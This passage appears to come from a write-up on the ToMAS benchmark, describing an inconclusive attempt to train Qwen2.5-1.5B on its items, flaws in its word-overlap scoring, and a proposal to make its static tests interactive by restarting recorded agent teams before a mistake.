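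Ishfaq and Melo also tried training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the 39 items. On 28 new items drawn from a different system, the trained and untrained versions gave identical answers and passed the same two items. They traced this to a setting that had made the changes to the model negligible, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training works. The scoring was also a problem because it counted words shared with the reference answer, and an answer can share many of those words and still be wrong about the teammate.

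ToMAS items are static tests in which a model reads the record up to the mistake and answers a question about it. To make them interactive, a tester could restart the recorded team just before the mistake, put the model being tested in place of the agent that made it, and let the team finish the job. A few restarts with the original agent would show how often the team recovers without the new model.
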